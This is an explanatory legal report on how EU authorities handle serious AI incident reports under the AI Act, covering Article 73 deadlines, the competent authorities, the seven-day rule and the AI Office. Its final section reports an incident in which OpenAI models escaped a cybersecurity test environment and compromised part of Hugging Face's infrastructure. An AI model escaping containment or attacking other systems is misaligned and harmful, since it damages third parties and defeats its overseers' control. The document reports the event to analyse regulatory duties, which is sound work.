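# How EU authorities handle serious incident reports under the AI Act

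## What must be reported, to which authority, and from when

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. Under Article 73, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must tell a national authority when the system causes serious harm, and the authority then has seven days to act. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, so the reporting procedure is still largely untried. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page has the amendment's official text.

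The Act takes its enforcement method from EU product-safety law, under which manufacturers are responsible for the safety of what they sell and national market surveillance authorities check goods on the market. Article 74(1), which the European Commission's *Article 74* page gives in its amended form, extends the Market Surveillance Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general EU law on product checks, withdrawals and recalls) to AI systems by counting them as products.

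The provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents involving it. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The duty doesn't cover systems that aren't high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use (Annex III of the Act) or its role in a regulated product (Annex I). The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, and AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product component. A hospital, bank or employer that uses a high-risk system under its own authority is a deployer and has lighter duties.

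### The four harms

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four harms. The examples for (a) to (c) come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

- **(a) Death, or serious harm to a person's health.** An AI system misreads a medical image, the doctor relies on it, and the patient gets the wrong treatment.
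- **(b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** A power substation is out of action for good, and a replacement will take years.
- **(c) Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights.** A recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.
- **(d) Serious harm to property or the environment.** The AI safety control in a gas boiler fails, and the fire guts a house.

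An incident is reportable only if harm has occurred. Article 73 does not require providers to report near misses, which the OECD calls "AI hazards". The link between the system and the harm can be indirect. The Commission's draft applies a but-for test (without the malfunction, the harm would not have occurred in that form) and accepts that a human decision may come between the system and the harm, as with the doctor above. It excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected use by the people operating the system.

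Harm (c) is the hardest to interpret, and the only one of the four defined without the word "serious". Read literally, it would make every breach of, say, data protection law by a high-risk system reportable. The European Commission rejects that reading in its draft, arguing that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents and that authorities would otherwise receive too many reports that need no action. It would count only infringements that interfere significantly with Charter rights "on a large scale". That brings the Act close to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which requires a serious violation. But the Act itself does not include that word in (c), and the draft is inconsistent about scale, since one of its examples of indirect harm is a single person who loses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable.

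The Commission judges damage to property mainly by whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose. It does not treat the repair cost as decisive, but suggests that the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. The test for infrastructure is stricter, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The permanent loss of patient records or civil registries would qualify, but a blackout that ends when engineers restart the grid normally would not.

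### Deadlines

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must generally report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In any event, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. If a person has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and the limit is 10 days. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure under (b) or a "widespread infringement".

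The Act's definition of a widespread infringement covers two situations. In one, an unlawful act harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the company responsible has its seat. In the other, the same operator commits the same kind of infringement in at least three member states at once. According to the European Commission, the event must also be a serious incident. This follows from the structure of Article 73, where the two-day limit only shortens the deadline for a report the provider already owes. If only large-scale rights infringements are reportable under harm (c), many of them will involve software sold in several countries, so the provider of a discriminatory hiring tool may have two days to report instead of 15.

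Because two days is very little time to find out why a system failed, Article 73(5) allows the provider to file an incomplete first report and complete it later. In the draft, the Commission applies this to infrastructure in particular, saying the provider should file even if nobody can yet tell whether the damage is irreversible.

Deployers will often see the harm first. Under Article 26(5), they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties.

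### The authority that receives the report

Providers must report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, regardless of where they are based. A Dutch company whose hiring software discriminates against applicants in Spain reports in Spain. If the software also discriminates against applicants in Portugal, the company reports in both countries. If the provider does not know exactly where the incident occurred, the deployer's place of business determines where to report, according to the Commission's draft.

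Most member states will have several market surveillance authorities, and Article 74 divides the work among them by type of system.

| High-risk system | Authority |
| --- | --- |
| Part of a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a toy or a lift | The authority that already supervises that product |
| Supplied or used by a regulated financial institution, in direct connection with its financial services | The national financial supervisor |
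| Biometrics for policing, border management, or justice and democracy; other Annex III systems for law enforcement, migration, or justice and democratic processes | The data protection authority, or another body that meets the same legal conditions |
| Any system for which an EU institution, body or agency is answerable under the Act | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Other Annex III systems, such as those for hiring or education | The market surveillance authority that the member state has named for them |

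The words "in direct connection" mean that one bank may deal with two authorities, because the financial supervisor covers its credit-scoring model but presumably not the tool it uses to screen job applications. Member states may also name a different authority for products and for finance if they ensure coordination, so a provider has to look up the national designation to know where to send a report. The European Data Protection Supervisor has no authority over the Court of Justice when the court acts in its judicial capacity.

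Since the Omnibus, some reports go to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, instead of the national authorities. These reports concern certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

### Where other reporting rules already apply

Banks, energy companies and makers of medical devices already had to report failures under other EU laws. To avoid double reporting, Article 73 requires them to report only harm (c), the infringement of fundamental rights.

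Under Article 73(10), the provider of an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, reports only rights infringements under the AI Act, to an authority that the member state chooses for the purpose. It reports deaths and injuries under the medical device rules. Software that analyses scans for diagnosis is usually a medical device, so the misread scan, the Commission's example of harm (a), would in most cases not reach an AI Act authority as a serious incident report.

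Article 73(9) is less clear. It gives the same relief for Annex III systems whose providers "are subject to" EU laws with equivalent reporting obligations. In its draft, the European Commission names three such laws: the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, which cover infrastructure operators among others, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms. The Commission concludes from the two directives that only rights infringements remain reportable for AI systems in critical infrastructure generally. Its example of a reportable infringement is a load-shedding system that repeatedly cuts power to poor districts because it uses a proxy for household income.

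That conclusion goes further than the wording of the Act, under which the provider's position matters, not the sector. A software firm that sells a load-shedding tool to a grid operator may not fall under either directive, even though its customer does. Under the Act's wording, that firm would still have to report a permanent loss of the grid within two days. The draft also contradicts itself, because in an earlier passage the Commission tells a provider in this position to treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act. If the broad reading prevails, harm (b) will cover few incidents.

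Makers of toys, lifts and most other products in Section A of Annex I get no such relief and may have to report the same event under two laws. Article 73 does not apply to cars, aircraft and marine equipment, which are in Section B, because the Act leaves those products almost entirely to their own legislation.

The Commission's 2025 draft listed machinery among the products subject to Article 73, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved it to Section B. The Commission must now add matching requirements, including ones that reflect Article 73, to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until it adds them, nobody can say what an incident report for an AI-controlled industrial robot will look like or who will receive it.

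### When the duty begins

Article 73 is in Chapter IX of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives that date for the article, and the Omnibus did not change it. The European Parliament and Council did postpone the core of Chapter III, partly because technical standards and national authorities were late. That chapter contains Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk. Article 6 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I products. Until then, the reporting duty formally applies, but there are no high-risk systems for it to cover.

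In December 2025, the Commission explained the effect to national delegates in a presentation on its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). It said that as long as Article 6 does not apply, no AI system counts as high-risk, and duties elsewhere in the Act "do not yet have practical effect". Its example was Article 86, on the right to an explanation of a decision, not Article 73. Unlike the final law, the proposal would have let the Commission bring the dates forward. But the legislators postponed the same parts of Chapter III, so the argument also holds for incident reports.

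*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, for the firms it supervises, gives the start of the reporting obligation as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. This is slightly imprecise about which articles apply, but providers can safely follow these dates. Older commentary that gives August 2026 as the start of incident reporting is out of date. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the same point about the high-risk regime as a whole.

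Even after those dates, many systems will stay outside the duty. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, the date that counts is that of the first unit of a given type and model. If a company lawfully sold one copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version for years, and an incident in 2031 would create no duty to report. The recitals set no threshold for a "significant" change, so whether software updated every few weeks stays outside the duty will depend largely on how that word is interpreted.

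The exemption for older systems has no end date for private users, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The deadline is 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems that entered service before 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* page.

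### The Commission's guidance

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance on the reporting duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, and Latvijas Banka, writing after the Omnibus, still calls the document a draft.

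The draft is unfinished. Several lists end in an ellipsis, and the one on when a provider should contact its notified body (the independent organisation that certifies certain products) is empty. The Commission also put off explaining how Article 73 fits with the reporting rules for products such as lifts and toys, promising to do so "at a later point". The Omnibus set no new deadline for any of this, and the first providers will need the answers by December 2027.

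## What an authority must do once a report arrives

An authority that receives a serious incident report must inform the fundamental rights bodies if the incident infringed people's rights, notify the European Commission, and take "appropriate measures" within seven days. Article 73 of the AI Act sets out these duties, but most of the detail is in the Market Surveillance Regulation, and the two laws are hard to reconcile on the seven-day deadline. Articles 73 to 82 of the AI Act and Articles 14 to 23 of the Market Surveillance Regulation govern the procedure.

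### Informing the rights bodies and the Commission

Under Article 73(7), an authority that receives a report of harm (c), the infringement of fundamental rights, must inform the national bodies that enforce EU law protecting those rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Member states had to publish a list of these bodies by 2 November 2024 (see the amended Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 73(7) does not limit the duty to the body whose field the incident concerns, so an authority may have to inform every body on its country's list. The duty does not cover reports of deaths, injuries or damage, but if a risk to fundamental rights emerges later in such a case, the authority must inform the bodies under Article 79.

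The duty to notify the Commission is broader. Under Article 73(11), authorities must immediately notify it of any serious incident, "whether or not they have taken action on it". They do so under Article 20 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). That article uses RAPEX, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. For other products, an authority uses RAPEX when it takes or plans a measure against a serious risk and the reasons for the measure or its effects extend beyond its own country. It also reports voluntary measures that a company takes against such a risk.

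Article 73(11) drops those conditions. A notification about an AI system may concern a single country and contain no measure, although Article 20 requires details of the measure, the product, its supply chain and the risk. The broader duty fits the European Commission's draft guidance, which says incident reports are meant to serve as an "early warning system" for harmful patterns. An authority in Spain may not know that software that failed there has also failed in Poland, but the Commission will know if both countries notify it.

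### The seven-day rule

Article 73(8) requires the authority to take appropriate measures "as provided for in Article 19" of the Market Surveillance Regulation within seven days of receiving the report. These are presumably calendar days, since the Act specifies working days elsewhere, as in Article 79.

Article 19 covers only products that present a serious risk. The authority must ensure that they are withdrawn or recalled if no other effective means would eliminate the risk, or else prohibit their supply. Under the AI Act's own definitions, withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have. The difference is large for software, because a ban on sales would not stop employers from using a discriminatory hiring tool they had already bought.

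EU law defines a risk as serious if the probability and severity of the harm together require rapid intervention by the authorities, even if the effects are not immediate. The authority must decide this through a risk assessment that considers the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur. It cannot call a risk serious merely because a safer product exists or would be feasible. Non-physical harm can also count, because the definition of risk includes "other public interests" protected by the relevant product law, and Article 79 of the AI Act includes fundamental rights among them.

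A serious incident is harm that has already happened, and it does not always mean there is a serious risk of more. Suppose the AI safety control in a gas boiler fails and a house burns down, but the manufacturer disables the control in every other boiler before it reports. The incident is still serious, but the risk may be gone, in which case the authority has nothing to order under Article 19. Article 73(8) still requires it to take "appropriate measures" within seven days.

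The most workable reading is that the authority has seven days to decide whether the risk is serious and, if it is, to act. The decision is the only thing Article 19 requires in every case. Article 73(11) supports this reading, because its words "whether or not they have taken action" would make little sense if every report had to lead to a measure. Article 14 also requires authorities to use their powers in proportion to the actual or potential harm, which would be difficult if they had to impose a measure every time.

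For lesser problems the authority can turn to Article 16. It applies to a product that is liable to compromise the health or safety of users, or that does not conform to the law. The authority must then require corrective action "without delay", but it sets the period itself, and the seven days do not apply. It can, for example, require the company to:

- bring the product into compliance;
- stop supplying it, or withdraw or recall it and alert the public;
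- destroy it or make it inoperable;
- add warnings, alert the users at risk or meet conditions before selling it, if the product is dangerous only in certain conditions or to certain users.

If the company does nothing, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the product and inform the public, the Commission and the other member states. The health and safety ground is of little use against a discriminatory hiring tool, so the authority would have to show that the tool breaches the AI Act. That is likely to take longer than showing that the tool treated some applicants unfairly.

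The provider's right to file an incomplete first report makes the authority's seven-day deadline harder to meet. Article 73 does not specify whether the seven days run from the first report or the complete one. The first report is the better starting point, because the provider meets its own deadline by filing it, and an early warning is of little use if the authority can ignore it until the complete report arrives. For critical infrastructure, the authority may therefore have to decide by the ninth day after the provider learned of the failure (two days for the report and seven for the authority). By then it may still be unclear whether a serious incident has occurred. The authority can reconsider when the complete report arrives, because its powers do not expire after seven days. Article 73 also attaches no consequence to missing the authority's deadline.

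### The company's right to be heard

Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation gives a company at least ten working days (about two weeks) to be heard before an authority takes any "measure, decision or order" against it. An authority that grants this full period cannot impose a measure within seven days of the report.

The authority may act before hearing the company if the urgency of the measure makes a hearing impossible, on grounds of "health or safety requirements or other grounds relating to the public interests" that the product law covers. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The authority can use this exception in discrimination cases too, because fundamental rights are among the interests that the AI Act protects.

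A finding of serious risk is strong evidence of urgency, because a risk is serious only if it requires rapid intervention. But it may not be enough. Article 18 lets an authority skip the hearing only if holding one is "not possible", and a company could argue that a sales ban might have waited another week. The authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, so it would be wise to explain separately why it did not hear the company first. Without urgency, it cannot lawfully impose a measure within the seven days unless the company has already had its hearing. This is another reason to read Article 73(8) as requiring a measure only where the risk is serious.

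The provider can avoid the conflict by acting voluntarily. Under Article 73(6), after reporting, it must in any case promptly investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the provider suspends the system on its own initiative, the authority does not need to issue an order or hold a hearing first and only has to notify the Commission.

### The slower procedure

The AI Act also has a longer procedure for AI systems that present a risk, serious or not. It begins when an authority has "sufficient reason" to think a system presents such a risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. A serious incident report will usually be reason enough. The authority must then evaluate whether the system complies with all the Act's requirements, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If fundamental rights are at risk, it must also cooperate with the bodies that protect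 those rights. The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation.

If the system does not comply, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company gets at most 15 working days, or less if the law on the product sets a shorter period. It has the same right to be heard beforehand. If the company fails to act, the authority must take provisional measures on its national market and notify the Commission and the other member states.

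Other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object, after which the measure counts as justified. If another authority objects, or if the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, Article 81 requires the Commission to decide within six months of the notification whether the measure is justified. If it is, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the state that took the measure must lift it. For AI practices that the Act prohibits, the three-month period is cut to 30 days and the six-month period to 60 days.

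Neither law explains how this procedure relates to the seven-day rule. Article 2 of the Market Surveillance Regulation partly answers the question, because it says the Regulation does not apply where a product law has more specific rules with the same objective. Article 79 of the AI Act therefore probably replaces Article 16 of the Regulation for AI systems that present a risk, while Article 16 still covers breaches that put nobody at risk. An authority that finds no serious risk in the first week would normally go on to an Article 79 evaluation. An authority that has already banned the system would normally do the same, because a ban under Article 19 of the Regulation is based on a risk assessment and does not determine whether the provider broke the AI Act.

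An AI system can pose a risk even when nobody has broken the Act. A hiring tool, for example, might pass every required test and still disadvantage a group that the tests did not cover. Under Article 82, an authority that finds such a risk in a compliant high-risk system must consult the relevant fundamental rights body and require the company to remove the risk. The Commission then reviews the national measures, with no fixed deadline. Article 80 covers systems that the provider has classed as not high-risk. Incident reports will rarely lead to that procedure, since a provider that files one has normally accepted that its system is high-risk. A complaint or a press article is more likely to trigger it.

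For AI in products such as toys and lifts, Article 74(4) replaces Articles 79 to 83 with the procedures in the law on that product, if those procedures ensure equivalent protection and have the same objective. It does not replace Article 73(8), so the seven-day deadline still applies. Makers of medical devices report only rights infringements under the AI Act, and it is doubtful whether procedures designed to protect patients' health have "the same objective" when the complaint is discrimination. If they do not, the authority would have to use Article 79.

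### Investigating the system

The provider investigates first, but it must cooperate with the authority and preserve the evidence. Article 73(6) forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider informs the authorities beforehand. It does not need their permission. Read literally, the ban covers only changes made as part of an investigation. But a patch that corrects the fault can destroy the same evidence, and Article 73(6) also requires corrective action without delay. A careful provider would tell the authority before patching and keep a copy of the old version.

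The authority's own powers come mainly from Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. It can demand technical documents and data wherever the company stores them, ask which other models share the same technical characteristics, enter business premises and carry out unannounced inspections. It can also obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. If nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, it can require a warning on the website or software through which users reach the product. If the company refuses, the authority can have access blocked, which could amount to switching off an AI system that runs online.

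National law affects how fast an authority can use these powers. A member state may let the authority act alone, or may require it to work through another public body or apply to a court. Cross-border cases can take longer. If a Spanish authority cannot get information from a Dutch provider, it may ask its Dutch counterpart for help under Article 22, and the reply can take 30 days. It can also ask the Dutch authority to take enforcement measures under Article 23.

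Article 74 of the AI Act adapts these powers to software. The European Commission's text lets authorities inspect systems and examine samples remotely. To check a hiring tool, an authority could presumably open an account under a cover name and submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Providers must also give authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for the authorities' work. Providers may have to give this access through an application programming interface, which lets the authority's software query the provider's directly.

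Access to source code is much narrower. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems;
- it has exhausted the tests and checks that the provider's data and documentation allow, or they have proved insufficient.

Under the first condition, the code must help to assess compliance, so wanting to know why an incident happened is not enough by itself. An authority could hardly meet the second condition within seven days.

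Article 78 requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it and delete it afterwards. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are the providers, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only staff of the market surveillance authority who have the right security clearance may see it.

### Files for the fundamental rights bodies

The Omnibus changed how a rights body obtains evidence about an incident. Under Article 77, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the body asks the market surveillance authority for the information or documents it needs for its mandate. The authority must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer. The amended article no longer limits this right to Annex III systems, so a body investigating discrimination by a medical device can also use it.

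The change makes the market surveillance authority an intermediary, which could slow rights bodies down. According to the recitals, however, these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly from companies. A data protection authority can still use its own powers, while an equality body with weaker ones may depend on the market surveillance authority.

Before the Omnibus became law, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission asked for changes to an EU note on interpreting Article 77. It wanted equality and human rights bodies to be able to "promptly and effectively obtain, understand and use" the documentation (*Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*). The amended article requires a machine-readable format and accessible language but sets no deadline in days.

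If the documents are not enough to determine whether an infringement occurred, the rights body can make a reasoned request for a technical test of the high-risk system. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the rights body.

### An example: a hiring tool in January 2028

A company sells the first copy of its CV-ranking software in mid-December 2027, after the high-risk rules have begun to apply. In one member state, the software systematically ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names lower, on a large enough scale that the infringement must be reported. The company did not develop the underlying general-purpose model, so the report goes to the national authority. Since only one country is affected, the company has 15 days to report. The dates below assume no public holidays.

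| Date in 2028 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3 January | The provider learns of the discrimination |
| 18 January | The provider reports on the last permitted day |
| 25 January | The authority's seven days end |
| 1 February | Ten working days for a hearing end, if the authority invited comments on 18 January |
| 2 February | The authority can issue an order after a full hearing |
| 23 February | The longest period for correcting the tool ends, if the order came on 2 February |

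The provider may wait until 18 January only if it could not establish a likely link between the tool and the discrimination any earlier. On that day the authority notifies the fundamental rights bodies and the Commission. The authority then has a week to decide how serious the risk is.

If employers are still using the tool, the authority has a good case for calling the risk serious, because the software continues to reject applicants every day and many of them will never find out why. The authority could use the urgency exception to order a recall by 25 January, which would disable the tool wherever employers use it, and hear the provider afterwards. It would first have to rule out milder means, such as a correction that the provider could install within days. The provider might object that the authority could have waited until 1 February, since the law gave the company itself 15 days to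 report.

If the provider has already switched the tool off for all its customers, the authority has little reason to skip the hearing. It can let the seven days pass without an order, examine the training data and test the tool under Article 79. The 2 February date for the order is optimistic, because it allows only two weeks for this evaluation.

Suppose the provider later switches the tool back on and fails to correct it by 23 February. On 24 February, the authority provisionally bans the tool and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have until 24 May to object, and if one of them does, the Commission has until 24 August to decide whether the ban stands.

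## When the EU's AI Office handles the report instead

The AI Office, which also supervises general-purpose AI models, has been the only authority for certain AI systems since July 2026. If one of these systems is high-risk, its provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Here too, there will be little to report before December 2027. Providers of the most capable models already have a separate duty to report incidents involving those models, and the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents with theirs.

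### The systems the AI Office supervises

Under Article 75(1), as the European Parliament and Council amended it, the AI Office alone supervises:

- systems built on a general-purpose AI model, if the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the system and the model;
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one that the EU has designated under its Digital Services Act.

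Most companies that build on general-purpose models use another company's model, so they stay under national supervision. For example, a firm that makes CV-ranking software with a model licensed from OpenAI reports to a national authority, but OpenAI would report to the AI Office if it sold such a tool itself.

Some systems stay with national authorities even if the provider developed the model:

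- systems related to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and toys;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities or regulated financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The European Data Protection Supervisor also keeps the systems that EU institutions supply or use.

The exception for police forces and banks covers only systems they provide themselves. If a model developer sells the police a tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer, and the national authority supervises the police force as deployer. The exception for justice doesn't cover election tools, although Annex III lists both under the same heading. All four exceptions belong to the rule on general-purpose models, so, read literally, they don't apply to systems built into a large platform.

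The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. The national authority remains responsible for all other deployers of the system, so a single incident can have two supervisors.

The Digital Services Act also applies to platforms. The recitals make the risk assessments and audits under that law the "first point of entry" for assessing a platform's AI, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. An incident report to the AI Office may therefore be of little use to the Commission officials who supervise the same platform under the Digital Services Act.

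### Where the report goes

Article 75(1a) carries over most of Article 73, including the provider's deadlines and the authority's seven days to act, but the provider sends the report to the AI Office instead of the country where the incident occurred. The AI Office must "promptly" pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based.

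Suppose a US company with its European base in Ireland sells a hiring tool built on its own model, and the tool discriminates against applicants in Portugal. The AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) does not require it to inform the Portuguese one. The Portuguese authority is still responsible for the Portuguese employers using the tool, and it may not know that they should stop using it. Many large US technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority could be informed of many incidents that happened elsewhere.

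Several other provisions fill part of this gap:

- **Rights infringements.** The AI Office takes over the duty to inform fundamental rights bodies. The text doesn't specify which country's bodies, but those where the infringement occurred are the sensible choice, since they have jurisdiction. This does not help if the harm is a death or an injury.
- **Reports from deployers.** Deployers must also inform the "relevant" authorities under Article 26(5). For a Portuguese employer that should mean the Portuguese authority, though someone could argue that for this system it is the AI Office.
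- **Measures.** Before the AI Office bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, it must notify the authority of each national market affected. If it acts against a serious risk, it should also have to use the EU's rapid alert system, because Article 73(8) refers to the notification procedures of the Market Surveillance Regulation.

None of these ensures that the country where the harm occurred will hear about an incident that leads to no measure. Article 73(11), under which national authorities notify the Commission of every serious incident, does not carry over, presumably because the AI Office is already part of the Commission. The AI Office could solve this by sending a copy of each report to the country concerned, which Article 75(1a) does not forbid.

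### How the AI Office and national authorities work together

A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to step in. Under Article 75(2a), the authority sends the request through its country's single point of contact. The request names the provider, describes the facts and the provisions at issue, and gives "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must tell the point of contact that it intends to use its powers or explain why it won't.

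Four months is much longer than the seven days that follow a provider's report. In the meantime, the national authority can act against local deployers, but it would need another law, such as data protection law, to act against the provider. Article 75a(2) also mentions requests from national authorities, with a lower threshold ("reason to suspect") and no deadline for the answer. The legislators don't explain why there are two versions. An authority with a strong case should use Article 75(2a), which at least entitles it to a reply.

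The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and some additional ones. It can order a company to explain its AI system and to keep data it may need for an investigation. During an inspection, its officials can copy records, question staff and seal premises. It must inform the local authority beforehand. If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge may check that the coercive measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

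The AI Office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, and the national officials then use their powers under their own law. If an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the relevant national authority must assist. A national authority can't veto a ban or recall on its market, and Article 75(1d) sets no minimum period between the notice and the decision.

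If the AI Office has opened a formal investigation, the company can offer commitments. Under Article 75b, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The power to reopen a case over incorrect information could be useful after an incident, when the company's early account of the cause may turn out to be wrong.

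National authorities and the Commission can also propose joint investigations under Article 74(11), which the AI Office coordinates. These investigations cover categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. Spain and Portugal could use one to examine hiring tools in general, but not to take a particular company's case back from the AI Office.

The AI Office can also help with purely national cases. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office for that information under Article 75(3). The Office must then supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days. This matters for the firm that licensed its model from OpenAI, because the firm may not know why the model behaved as it did.

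The Commission has drafted an implementing regulation on the AI Office's proceedings. It covers companies' access to the case file and the limitation periods for enforcement, which the Omnibus sets at five years. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, by Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš, broadly supports both parts. It asks for equal treatment on time limits and better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. Such protection is relevant to incidents because the best evidence may come from a provider's customers or staff, and the provider has a right to see the file. The Omnibus already excludes confidential information and correspondence with national authorities from that right.

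### The argument over central supervision

The European Parliament and Council justify the AI Office's role mainly on grounds of coherence. The Commission already has exclusive competence over general-purpose models and supervises the largest platforms, so it makes sense for the same body to look at the systems built on those models or into those platforms. This argument is strongest after an incident. If a hiring tool discriminates because of a flaw in its model, the AI Office can examine both the tool and the model, while a national authority would have to ask for information about the model. A single office can also notice when reports from several countries describe the same fault.

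The main objection to the AI Office handling reports is that national supervisors know some sectors better. A grid regulator, for example, knows more than an AI specialist in Brussels about what happens when a substation fails. This objection shaped the final text. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 exempted only systems related to Annex I products from the rule on general-purpose models. During the negotiations, the legislators added exemptions for critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border management, finance and the courts. According to the recitals, responsibility should stay national in certain cases, particularly "where there is specific sectoral supervision".

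Distance is also a problem, because a national authority can lose control of a case while its own residents are being harmed. The four-month deadline and the notice before a ban reduce this problem but don't solve it. The reporting route makes it worse by sending reports to the provider's country. It's hard to see why the legislators chose that country, since the country where the harm occurred has more use for the information.

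### Incidents involving the most capable models

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable models on the market, to track and document serious incidents. They must report these to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The duty attaches to the model, so it covers incidents whether or not a high-risk system was involved. It has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Article 55 doesn't specify how many days providers have to report, and the AI Office has no seven-day deadline to respond.

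It is also unclear which incidents count. The definition in Article 3(49) refers to an AI system, not a model, and none of its four harms is a cyberattack as such. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which OpenAI signed in 2025, does treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, and gives signatories five days to file a first report. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that signatories must also take account of near misses when they reassess risks, although the Act never mentions them. But the code has limited legal effect, as the recitals of the Omnibus acknowledge, and a company that hasn't signed it has only the Act to follow.

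### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the AI Office. Whether OpenAI had to notify the office is disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

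The case for a duty to report depends largely on harm (d), serious harm to property. If the Commission applied the test in its draft guidance on high-risk systems, it would ask whether Hugging Face could still use its servers for their purpose. A company that cleans up and restarts within days might not have suffered serious harm by that test. A duty to report is easier to establish under the Code of Practice, because a break-in at another company is the kind of cybersecurity breach it covers.

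The other difficulty is that the models were being tested. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition does not fit an escape well, even when the escaped model attacks another company's servers in the real world. The exemption would not apply to any OpenAI model that was already on the market.

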